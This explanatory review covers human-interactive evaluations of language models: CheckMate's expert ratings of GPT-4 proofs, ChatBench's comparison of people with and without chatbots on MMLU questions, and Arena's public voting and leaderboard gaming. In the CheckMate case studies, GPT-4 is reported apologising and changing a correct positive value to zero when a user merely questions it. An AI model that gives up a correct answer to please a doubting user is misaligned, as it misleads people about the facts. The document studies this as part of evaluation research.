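The first was Hurwitz's theorem, which states that for any irrational number ξ, infinitely many fractions *p*/*q* in lowest terms satisfy |ξ − *p*/*q*| < 1/(√5·*q*²). A copying error had restricted *p* and *q* to positive whole numbers, which makes the statement false for negative ξ. If ξ is −√2, for example, every positive fraction is more than 1.41 away, but the bound is never more than 0.45. The second, "Tamref's Last Theorem", gave 2ˣ + 2ˣ = 2ˣ⁺¹ as the only form of solution to *n*ˣ + *n*ʸ = *n*ᶻ. This error was in ProofWiki's original wording, which did not account for *n* = 0.

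Participants behaved much as they did with the other problems. Collins and colleagues think that experienced mathematicians repaired the statements from memory without noticing. Some participants typed only a theorem's name, so the prompt didn't contain the error. On Hurwitz's theorem, all three models accepted the faulty condition when they received it, and even Hart's commentary on GPT-4's attempt repeats it without remark. GPT-4 did better on the second theorem, where it either mentioned *n* = 0 or specified that it was looking for non-trivial solutions.

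This was more a lucky accident than a proper test, and two theorems are too few to estimate a detection rate. But researchers could easily plant false statements in a study like this one, since they would know the right answers in advance.

### What three experts found by probing GPT-4

A score of 3 means a proof has a critical error, but it doesn't show where the error came from. To find that out, Hart and two other team members, Wenda Li and Timothy Gowers, held long conversations with GPT-4 and wrote up what they saw.

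Hart asked GPT-4 to show that 1 + *a*ⁿ = 2ᵐ has no whole-number solutions when *n* and *m* are greater than 1. GPT-4 began well by observing that *a* must be odd, writing *a* as 2*k* + 1, and expanding *a*ⁿ into 1 + 2*kn* + 4*s*, where 4*s* collects all the terms that are clearly divisible by 4. The left side should then be 2 + 2*kn* + 4*s*, but GPT-4 forgot to add the 1 and wrote 1 + 2*kn* + 4*s* = 2ᵐ. This slip is dangerous because the left side is now odd and the right side is even, so the proof appears complete. Hart asked for corrections and then for new attempts. GPT-4's strategy was good each time, but a different algebraic mistake spoiled each attempt.

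Hart also asked GPT-4 to prove that 3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + …))) and suggested removing one square root at a time. Since 3² = 1 + 2×4, the next root must equal 4, and since 4² = 1 + 3×5, the one after that must equal 5, so a pattern appears. GPT-4 followed this suggestion but miscalculated on each attempt. Hart concluded that high school algebra held it back more often than the depth of the mathematics.

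Li, a specialist in formal mathematics, altered familiar problems to test whether GPT-4 had only memorized the solutions. It did well when he relaxed an assumption or substituted particular numbers. Then he asked whether it was sure that (√2 − 2)² was greater than 0. The value is about 0.34, but GPT-4 apologized and changed its answer to zero, and it corrected itself only when Li questioned the change. He suspects that training on human feedback made the model act as if the user is right. In an interactive evaluation, a participant who doubts the model's answers could therefore get different answers from one who trusts them.

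Gowers, a Fields medalist, varied small, unusual problems to find the limits of what GPT-4 could do. He asked for a set of at least five primes whose smallest member equals the number of members. GPT-4 gave 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29, which is correct but strange, since most people would take the first five primes from 5 upwards. The numbers it gave are evenly spaced and often appear in articles about primes. When Gowers raised the minimum size to six, GPT-4 gave six primes starting with 7 and wrote that 6 equalled 7. He thought it tended to use ready-made examples rather than reason about what an example had to look like. He also recorded successes, such as competent differentiation, that he found hard to dismiss as parroting.

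In the case studies, the experts explain errors that are only counted in the ratings. But they knew which model they were using and chose what to try next, so their expectations may have shaped what they found, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. The case studies also can't show how common each failure was.

### Adapting the platform

Collins and colleagues published CheckMate's code with a guide for people in other fields. Researchers can swap the theorems for their own tasks by replacing a folder of files. They can also rewrite the instructions, connect other models, and change how many models a participant tries before ranking them, or drop the ranking. The two scales are simple to reword, but adding a third takes more programming because the code that saves answers and reveals each page is written for two.

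Collins and colleagues demonstrated this approach only in mathematics. Researchers can add a new rating scale to the software in an afternoon, but they also need participants who can apply it, and even the mathematicians sometimes failed to. The findings may not carry over to other domains either. For example, Collins and colleagues recommend concise replies for mathematics but note that patients might prefer longer, more sympathetic ones.

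### Mathematics in 2026

Since the algebra errors of 2023, language models have been credited with solving much harder problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had used an AI model two months earlier to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow.

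Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a proof assistant, software that checks a proof after someone has rewritten it as code. Every step must follow from definitions and earlier results, so a dropped 1 like the one in Hart's example would make the check fail. Writing such code used to be very slow. Collins and colleagues mention that one team needed 11 years to verify a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres.

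Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof a day after its release. The volunteers established four things:

- The formal statement, which was already in the shared library Mathlib, correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
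- The proof is valid, according to Lean's own kernel and several other checkers.

The first of these still needs people. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, gives the same reason why formal checking doesn't replace human scrutiny. CheckMate's faulty version of Hurwitz's theorem illustrates the risk. It is false, so Lean would accept no proof of it. But if the copying error had also limited ξ to positive numbers, the statement would have been true, and Lean would have accepted a proof of a narrower theorem than the mathematician wanted.

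A certificate also doesn't explain anything. Alpöge published no readable paper. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, his attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects distilling the ideas to take years. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) had already observed in September that mathematicians were using Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way.

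### What ratings can still measure

Several recent evaluations use software to check correctness. *FormalProofBench* (2026) gives models 200 graduate-level problems and up to 40 turns with a search tool and a code tool, then scores the finished proofs automatically. Lean's public leaderboard also scores solutions automatically, and anyone may submit them. *MathCoPilot* (2026) is closer to CheckMate's subject because it is a system for people and AI to do research together. When a first attempt at a formal proof fails, it displays the unproved parts separately and works on each, leaving open any that Lean does not accept. Its developers tested this on 21 problems and also used Lean to determine which were solved.

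A new version of CheckMate could use the same method to improve its weakest measurement, the correctness score. The checker would score complete proofs for correctness, and participants would rate only how much each proof helped. People could then no longer give false proofs full marks for correctness, and the correlation between correctness and helpfulness would no longer depend on one person's impression of both.

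Checking proofs in Lean would work for only some of the conversation. Many of the queries in MathConverse were requests for a definition, an example or a single step, and when a user asks for intuition, there is no formal proof to check. Even a full proof in ordinary language must first be translated into Lean, and the translation may fix or introduce a mistake without anyone noticing.

People still have to judge whether a reply answers their question, whether they can follow it, and whether it tells them something new. Anthropic's staff divided the work this way on an earlier result by Claude related to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, two mathematicians studied what was new and how it related to previous work, while a colleague and Claude produced a version that Lean could check.

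Ratings of clarity would also have a validity problem, because readers can feel that they understand an argument when they don't. A stronger test would be to have the participant explain the key step afterwards or adapt the proof to a slightly different theorem. Gowers tested GPT-4 in much the same way by changing the number of primes from five to six.

Interaction traces may also become more valuable as evidence of who contributed what. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) recommends that evaluations record the target statement, human interventions and review history along with the result. The need for such records varies a good deal between projects. Torres cites a *Quanta* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. A participant would have almost nothing to rate in a single-prompt exchange,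 but a trace of Alpöge's months with Claude could show which of his interventions mattered.

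## ChatBench: one test in mathematics, physics and moral judgement

CheckMate recorded what mathematicians thought of each reply but not whether they ended up with a valid proof. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) instead used questions with known answers, and ran the same experiment in mathematics, physics and moral judgement. A model's score when tested alone poorly predicted how well people did with its help. The size and direction of the gap between the two depended on both the subject and the model.

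### Turning an exam question into a conversation

The researchers took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the benchmark that supplied the 30 questions in HALIE's quizzes. Of these, 228 were in mathematics (95 elementary, 95 high school and 38 college), 84 in conceptual physics and 84 on moral scenarios. Because MMLU contains some faulty questions, they used only ones that an earlier team had checked by hand. They then ran OpenAI's o1 model on the questions and rechecked any it got wrong.

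The main study recruited 650 American crowd workers through the website Prolific. The software randomly assigned each participant a subject, twelve questions and one of two models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Participants answered three questions alone and nine with the model, which they knew only as "AI Chatbot", and rated their confidence before each question. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question and could not copy and paste, but could otherwise use it as they liked.

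The nine-question part had two versions. In the answer-first condition, participants answered each question alone and then again with the chatbot, which shows how the chatbot changed each person's answer. But people may use a chatbot differently once they have already worked on a problem. In the direct-to-AI condition, other participants therefore had the chatbot from the start, which is probably closer to ordinary use.

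Participants earned $5 for about 25 minutes' work, plus 10 cents per correct answer. In pilot studies, the bonus raised accuracy by only about three percentage points. There was little sign that it tempted people to look up answers elsewhere. In 63 of the 66 cases where someone switched from a wrong answer to a right one, the chatbot had given the new answer. The public dataset holds 7,336 conversations, including those from the pilots, which the main results leave out.

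Chang and colleagues scored the model alone, people alone, and people working with the model on the same questions, so that differences in difficulty couldn't explain differences in the scores. The score for people alone is the baseline for judging whether the model helped. Records of ordinary chatbot use don't allow this comparison, because the questions differ from those in benchmarks and researchers rarely know what the user was trying to find out.

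### One question tested by both routes

One of the elementary questions is which of these numbers does not become 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred: (A) 458, (B) 463, (C) 547 or (D) 559. Whole numbers from 450 to 549 round to 500, so the answer is D.

Chang and colleagues gave such questions to the models in two ways. In a letter-only test, which many leaderboards use, they told the model to reply with a single letter, so it had to choose without showing any working. In a free-text test, they sent the question and the options with no instructions and let the model reply at any length. They then used GPT-4o to extract the final answer. They ran each test 50 times per question because a model's replies vary.

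In an invented example, a participant reads the question, thinks the answer is C, and types "which numbers round to 500?" The model rounds to the nearest ten and replies "495 to 504". She sees that none of her four options is in that range and adds "to the nearest hundred". The model gives the correct range and she chooses D. But if she had asked "what number can't round to 500?", the model might have answered 600, which is correct but isn't one of the options. She might then have kept C, and the study would have recorded a wrong joint answer on a question that the model could easily solve.

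### How far the scores differed

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each subject and model. The letter-only scores are for a version of the test in which the model first saw five solved examples.

| Subject and model | Person alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | Joint, direct to AI | Joint, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics, GPT-4o | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 | 90 |
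| Elementary mathematics, Llama | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| High school mathematics, GPT-4o | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 | 73 |
| High school mathematics, Llama | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| College mathematics, GPT-4o | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 | 52 |
| College mathematics, Llama | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
| Conceptual physics, GPT-4o | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
| Conceptual physics, Llama | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
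| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
| Moral scenarios, Llama | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 | 74 |

Letter-only scores differed from the joint score by 21 points on average and were usually lower, while free-text scores differed by 10. Much of the apparent gap between static and interactive results therefore arose because the letter-only format stopped the models from working through the problem. In elementary mathematics, for example, Llama scored 43% when it had to answer with a single letter and 88% when it could write freely.

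The gap between the two models was also much smaller when people used them. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points on the free-text test, but by only 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who answered on their own first. The smaller gap might reasonably change a company's choice between a large model and a cheap one that runs on a phone.

Averages can hide disagreement, so Chang and colleagues also compared the free-text and joint scores question by question. The correlation was 0.45 for direct-to-AI and 0.46 for answer-first. Noise could have lowered these correlations, since only a handful of people answered each question with each model. To estimate its effect, the researchers simulated participants who were exactly as accurate as the model. If the model got a question right 80% of the time and eight people had answered it, they drew eight answers, each with an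 80% chance of being right. The correlations between these simulated scores and the model's own ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, so noise explains only a small part of why the observed correlations were well below 1.

Knowing how people scored alone helps a little in predicting the joint score. Predictions from a formula that combined the person-alone and model-alone scores correlated with the joint score at 0.63 for direct-to-AI and 0.55 for answer-first, which leaves most of the variation between questions unexplained.

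### Mathematics, physics and moral scenarios compared

In mathematics, people scored much higher with GPT-4o than alone, but lower than GPT-4o did by itself. On the college questions, people scored 28% alone and 52% with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o alone scored 73%. With Llama, people's scores were close to the model's own at all three levels.

The physics results for GPT-4o followed the same pattern. People improved from 55% to 84% with GPT-4o's help, still well short of the 97% the model scored alone. With Llama, they scored 67% or 73%, depending on the condition, while the model alone scored 62%. People and Llama may have done better together than either did alone, but their advantage over Llama alone was not statistically significant.

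The moral scenarios gave different results from the other subjects, and the results varied by model. GPT-4o alone scored 72% and people alone scored 73%, while together they scored slightly higher (79% or 78%). None of these differences was significant, so GPT-4o, which added 29 points in physics, had no clear effect here. Llama alone scored only 49%, while people scored 79% without it and 72% or 74% with it. This was the only combination of subject and model in which people did worse with help than without. The drop may be due to chance, but the lead of more than 20 points that people using Llama had over Llama alone is not. Llama did people little harm despite its low score on these questions.

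One likely reason is that people already had opinions about the scenarios. Participants were more confident about them than about any other subject, so they had reason to reject a bad answer. In pilots, people tended to accept the model's first answer to college mathematics questions, so ChatBench included fewer of them. Participants who answered on their own first also did slightly better with Llama in all five rows than those who used it from the start. This would make sense if already having an answer helps people reject a weak model's mistakes, but the difference in each row is small.

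Small differences between rows warrant caution. Without help, people assigned to Llama scored 40% on college mathematics, while those assigned to GPT-4o scored 28% on the same task.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used the answer-first data to estimate how much of a model's evidence participants already had. The overlap was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in the moral scenarios. Low overlap should leave more room for a person and a model to correct each other, but it can't fully explain the differences between subjects, because physics and the moral scenarios had similarly low overlap and very different results.

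### What happened in the conversations

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the interaction traces to find out why the scores differed. Only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning that the participant's first substantive message was a near-exact version of the question, the model answered, and the participant submitted that answer. The figure would probably have been higher if participants could have pasted the question. The researchers disabled pasting because people who ask their own questions don't have them written on the screen. That is true of many questions, but students can often copy homework questions.

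To see how conversations introduced errors, the researchers looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 free-text trials but that a participant got wrong with its help. The table shows what the model told the participant in these cases.

| What the model told the participant | GPT-4o (over 300 conversations) | Llama (116 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
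| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

So only a minority of these failures happened because people rejected good advice. More often, the model never gave the correct answer, although it could reliably do so when given the full question. In 69% of the GPT-4o cases and 58% of the Llama cases, the participant did not begin with a near-exact version of the question. Many asked a related but ambiguous question, such as a mathematics problem with a crucial number missing.

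Participants also gave correct final answers to some questions that the model had answered correctly in fewer than 10% of free-text trials. In nearly half of these cases (49% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama), the model had given the participant the right answer, perhaps because the participant had phrased the question in a way the model handled better. In about a tenth, the model began with a wrong or unclear answer and improved during the conversation.

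In other conversations, the participant chose correctly even though the model's last answer was wrong. This happened more often with Llama. Some of these participants had caught a mistake, but a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The counts include these lucky guesses, so they overstate how often people noticed errors.

In the answer-first condition, participants working with a model corrected 54% of the answers they had got wrong alone and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Even so, GPT-4o's joint score was below its free-text score on 57% of questions and above it on only 15%. Llama's joint score was below its free-text score on 39% of questions and above it on 44%.

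### Whether people and a model beat the model alone

Two later analyses of the ChatBench data appear to disagree. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, report that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Kong and colleagues found the reverse, with GPT-4o alone at 88.4% and people working with it at 85.1%.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of static test. In their main comparison, Riedl and Weidmann use the average letter-only scores across the 396 questions, which are 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama. GPT-4o averaged about 87% on the free-text test, while people using it averaged about 78%, so by this measure adding a person lowered accuracy. The free-text test is the fairer comparison because people normally let a chatbot explain its answers.

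The same problem affects Riedl and Weidmann's finding that people improved even on questions the model could not solve alone. They identified those questions using letter-only scores, and Llama could solve many of them when it was allowed to write. Another of their analyses is more convincing because it uses the free-text scores. They estimate that, on questions both the person and the model would probably get wrong alone, pairs did 4.6 points better than if they had relied on whichever of the two was more accurate. Conversation seems to help on hard questions, but with GPT-4o it doesn't help enough to make up for the losses on easier ones.

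Kong and colleagues also found that when participants' first answers differed from GPT-4o's, they followed GPT-4o 70% of the time. The researchers simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using only the participant's stated confidence and the model's usual accuracy on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o 92% of the time and would have raised the joint score from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, however, it did 1.4 points worse than the real participants. Participants could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule did not use, so this result is some of the better evidence that they did more than guess when they overruled the model. But Kong and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had recommended a particular option. Their results therefore provide little evidence about conversations that produced no clear answer, the most common kind of failure with GPT-4o.

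### Assigned questions and paid participants

ChatBench is more controlled than ordinary use, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently when asking their own questions. Participants answered 13 questions in a row, including one attention check, and had little at stake. Someone who needs an answer might supply the missing number or ask a third time. They might also know the background to their question, whereas a participant seeing a physics problem for the first time may not know which details matter.

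Multiple choice makes the task easier in one way, because the options can reveal that a reply has missed the point, as in the rounding example. People don't usually have such options outside an exam. The format also gives the free-text test an advantage, since the model always received the options, while participants often didn't pass them on. Open questions without options would make the comparison between people and the model fairer, but they would be harder to grade.

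The results may also depend on who takes part. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each participant's ability alone and with a model, and found a correlation of only 0.34 between the two. It rose to 0.64 among participants who had answered six questions alone instead of three, so part of the reason for the low correlation was that people were measured with so few questions. Still, the people who do best alone aren't always those who do best with a chatbot, so two studies could recruit groups with identical exam results and get different joint scores.

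### An answer key for moral questions

Each moral question describes two actions and asks whether each is clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) includes an example about driving very fast, first on a racetrack and then in the suburbs, for which the correct option is "Not wrong, Wrong". Participants score only if both judgements match the answer key, so part of the difficulty comes from the format.

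The scenarios come from ETHICS, a dataset that American crowd workers labelled. To check whether the labels were peculiar to the United States, its developers asked ten annotators in India to judge each short scenario. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) reports that the majority view in India matched the American label 93.9% of the time. The developers suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. The answer key is clearly not arbitrary. But each question contains two scenarios, and if mismatches were independent, the majority view in India would match both labels only about 88% of the time (0.939²). A perfect score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the key.

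Some scenarios also leave out facts needed to judge them. Ma and colleagues mention one in which the narrator cut many of the children's hair last week. Whether that was wrong depends on who the narrator was and whether anyone had agreed to it. When Ma and colleagues told an earlier Google model to think step by step, its accuracy on these questions fell from 57% to 53%, although the same instruction usually helps in mathematics.

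In ChatBench, GPT-4o similarly scored at least 25 points higher in free text than with letters only at every level of mathematics, but on the moral scenarios it scored 72% in free text and 80% with letters only. The five solved examples probably explain the lower free-text score on the moral scenarios, because without them its letter-only score was 71%. Examples of what the answer key counts as "clearly wrong" seem to have helped GPT-4o more on these scenarios than the chance to reason.

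Other researchers interpret such labels cautiously. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) measures whether social pressure moves models towards or away from the ETHICS labels, but does not treat them as objective moral truth. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) warns that majority labels can hide minority views and treats disagreement as meaningful, not simply as error.

An improvement in the joint score can therefore mean different things in mathematics and moral judgement. A participant who changes 547 to 559 after talking to the chatbot has corrected a mistake. One who changes "not wrong" to "wrong" may have noticed a detail she had missed, or may have replaced her own opinion with a more common one, and either would raise the score. Researchers could separate the two by asking participants for their own view as well as what they think most Americans would say.

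## Arena: public votes on open-ended conversations

Every ChatBench question had a correct option, but many requests people make to chatbots, such as writing a wedding speech or planning a weekend in Lisbon, have no single correct answer. Arena is a public website that ranks models on such requests by having visitors compare two answers and vote for the better one. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and later became LMArena and then Arena. Its votes are a good record of what visitors prefer, but they reflect correctness only when visitors can spot mistakes. The rankings also depend on who votes and how developers prepare for Arena.

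### How votes become ratings

A visitor types any prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". She can keep talking to both models or vote at once for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after she votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024. The average conversation had only 1.3 turns, so most votes compared a single reply from each model.

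Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. If *d* is model A's rating minus model B's, the probability that A wins a vote is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%, of the votes between them. Software finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. The ratings can compare two models even if voters never saw them together. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of the votes between A and C.

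Careless voting shrinks these gaps. Suppose 30% of visitors click at random and the rest prefer A 64% of the time. A then wins 0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 60% of the votes, and its lead appears to be 69 points instead of 100. The ranking stays the same if the random clicks fall evenly on all models, but a gap can easily become too small to detect, and the gaps between leading models are already small. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated first place from fiftieth in May 2026. By the formula above, the top model would beat the fiftieth in just 57% of votes.

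The formula also assumes that one rating per model is enough to predict votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their ratings predicted. Such versions differ in only a few details, so voters judge them on those details. The error matters to a company deciding whether its new version is an improvement, but correcting it barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

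Comparisons avoid much of the drift that affects absolute scores. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote, presumably because better models had raised everyone's expectations. Star ratings would have shown a decline in these unchanged models. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat.

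### Visitors compared with experts

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley judge a sample of the same battles without knowing which model was which. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Every battle in the sample paired GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, with one of two weaker models.

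| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors agreed with first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors agreed with second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, visitors | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, first expert | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, second expert | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence of decent vote quality, and attributed most of the shortfall to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But much of the agreement could arise by chance, because one model was so much stronger. Ignoring ties, a visitor who picks GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time and an expert who independently picks it 89% of the time will agree on about 75% of battles. Visitors and the first expert agreed on 73%. In the battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo, chance agreement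 would be 67% with one expert and 71% with the other, and visitors agreed with both experts more often than that.

The win rates are better evidence for the order of the models than for the distances between them. Everyone put GPT-4-Turbo ahead, but the visitors' win rate of 81% corresponds to a lead of about 250 points, and the first expert's 89% to about 370. Today's leading models are closer together than those of early 2024, when these data were collected, and their errors are presumably harder to spot, so the old agreement rates probably overstate the reliability of current votes between them.

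### The platform in 2026

Arena is now a company. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, a piece of investor research, reports that it had 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors by June 2026. It sells evaluations and a service that chooses which model should handle a request. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, its valuation reached $1.7 billion, and its backers include companies whose models it ranks, which is a conflict of interest. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check the method but can't reproduce the full leaderboard.

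Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that remove votes on repeated prompts (about 10% of votes), votes on prompts that try to make a model reveal its name (under 4%), and votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. Arena gives rarely seen pairings extra weight so that popular models don't dominate the calculation. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Beside each model's rank, Arena now shows a "rank spread", the best and worst positions compatible with the uncertainty in the scores.

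Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. These votes come with longer and harder prompts, but Arena found two new biases in them. Visitors favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula to keep the biases out of the ratings, though this method can correct only biases that someone has noticed.

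### Length, formatting and tone

Voters like long answers with headings and bullet points. Arena adjusts for this with style control, which works in the same way as the corrections above. The formula for each vote includes the differences in length and formatting between the two answers as well as the gap in ratings, and the software estimates the effect of each difference from the votes. For example, if model A leads model B by 60 points, but A's answers are usually twice as long and voters treat that extra length as worth 40 points, A's style-controlled lead is 20. Style control has been Arena's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that uses the same method for its own ratings.

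The adjustment is sensible but crude. A longer answer sometimes wins because it covers something the shorter one left out, and style control discounts part of that real advantage. The value of length also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, so it went back to unadjusted ratings for that leaderboard. Recent models had also become more emotionally expressive, and Arena introduced a separate "sentiment control" to adjust for tone.

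Adjustments of this kind can't detect a short, plain, confident falsehood. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer made up something Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human data to AI developers, so it has a reason to disparage free public votes. Its figure is far above the 17% to 27% disagreement between visitors and experts in 2024, but the samples aren't comparable because GPT-4-Turbo's superiority made agreement easy in the 2024 sample.

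### Private testing and Llama 4

Developers can test several unreleased variants of a model on Arena at once, under anonymous labels. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited about 2 million battles and counted 27 private variants from Meta in the three months leading up to its Llama 4 release. Google had 10 in the same period, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on Arena.

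Their main objection is that every score contains some luck, so a developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best one will publish a lucky score. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this by entering the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different variants scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

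LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. It correctly points out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise, but Singh and colleagues object precisely to picking the higher of two noisy scores. LMArena also points out that the gains Singh and colleagues simulated depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive after the release.

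LMArena is probably right that luck affects a model's score less as new votes come in. Developers still benefit from choosing a variant that suits Arena's voters, and LMArena considers this good because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is good depends on whether the variant these voters prefer is also the best for everyone else.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena, and users who tried the model could not see why. An article reposted under the title *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* explains that the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one available to the public. According to Surge AI, when asked what time it was, it responded with bold text, emojis and a list of options. Willison (2025) quotes Meta's chief executive,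 Mark Zuckerberg, as acknowledging that the released version had no such tuning and therefore ranked lower. The second-place ranking reflected real votes, but for a different version from the one people could use.

Singh and colleagues also argue that heavy testing gives large companies more data to train on. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a static test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment does not directly measure how people would vote. The result is still decent evidence that a developer can improve a model on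 Arena's prompts without improving it much on other tasks.

Arena's rules have since changed, but less than the critics wanted. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April, Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. A company that shows a model on Arena shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena will remove the model if they differ. These rules would have caught the mismatch between the tested and released versions of Maverick. Singh and colleagues had also asked for a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and the publication of every score. Arena still lets developers test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw models, and it shares conversations from the tests with them.

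### Votes cast in bad faith

A high rank is worth money, so people may try to manipulate the rankings. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated several kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes, including dishonest voting and prompts chosen to suit one model. Each strategy could raise a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and a combination could raise one by up to 45. Bradley–Terry ratings are vulnerable because they are relative, so a false vote between two models can also change a third model's rating.

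These results come from stored data that had not been cleaned by Arena's current filters, and the largest gains required fake votes equal to about 10% of the total. On the live text leaderboard, which had 5.8 million votes in April 2026 according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), that would mean more than half a million fake votes. Smaller gains took far fewer votes, and Fleisig and colleagues found that nearly every model they tested could achieve them. Because the leading models are so close together, a gain of a few places may be enough for someone trying to cheat.

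### Who votes

Even honest votes come from an unusual group. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Arena doesn't publish its voters' ages or occupations, so outside researchers can't reweight the votes to match the general population.

HUMAINE, a demographically balanced study by Petrova and colleagues, was designed to fix this. Participants had to send at least three messages before judging, and they compared the models on four specific qualities and named an overall winner. The researchers fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each language model one overall rating plus an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group, and they weighted the groups by their share of the census.

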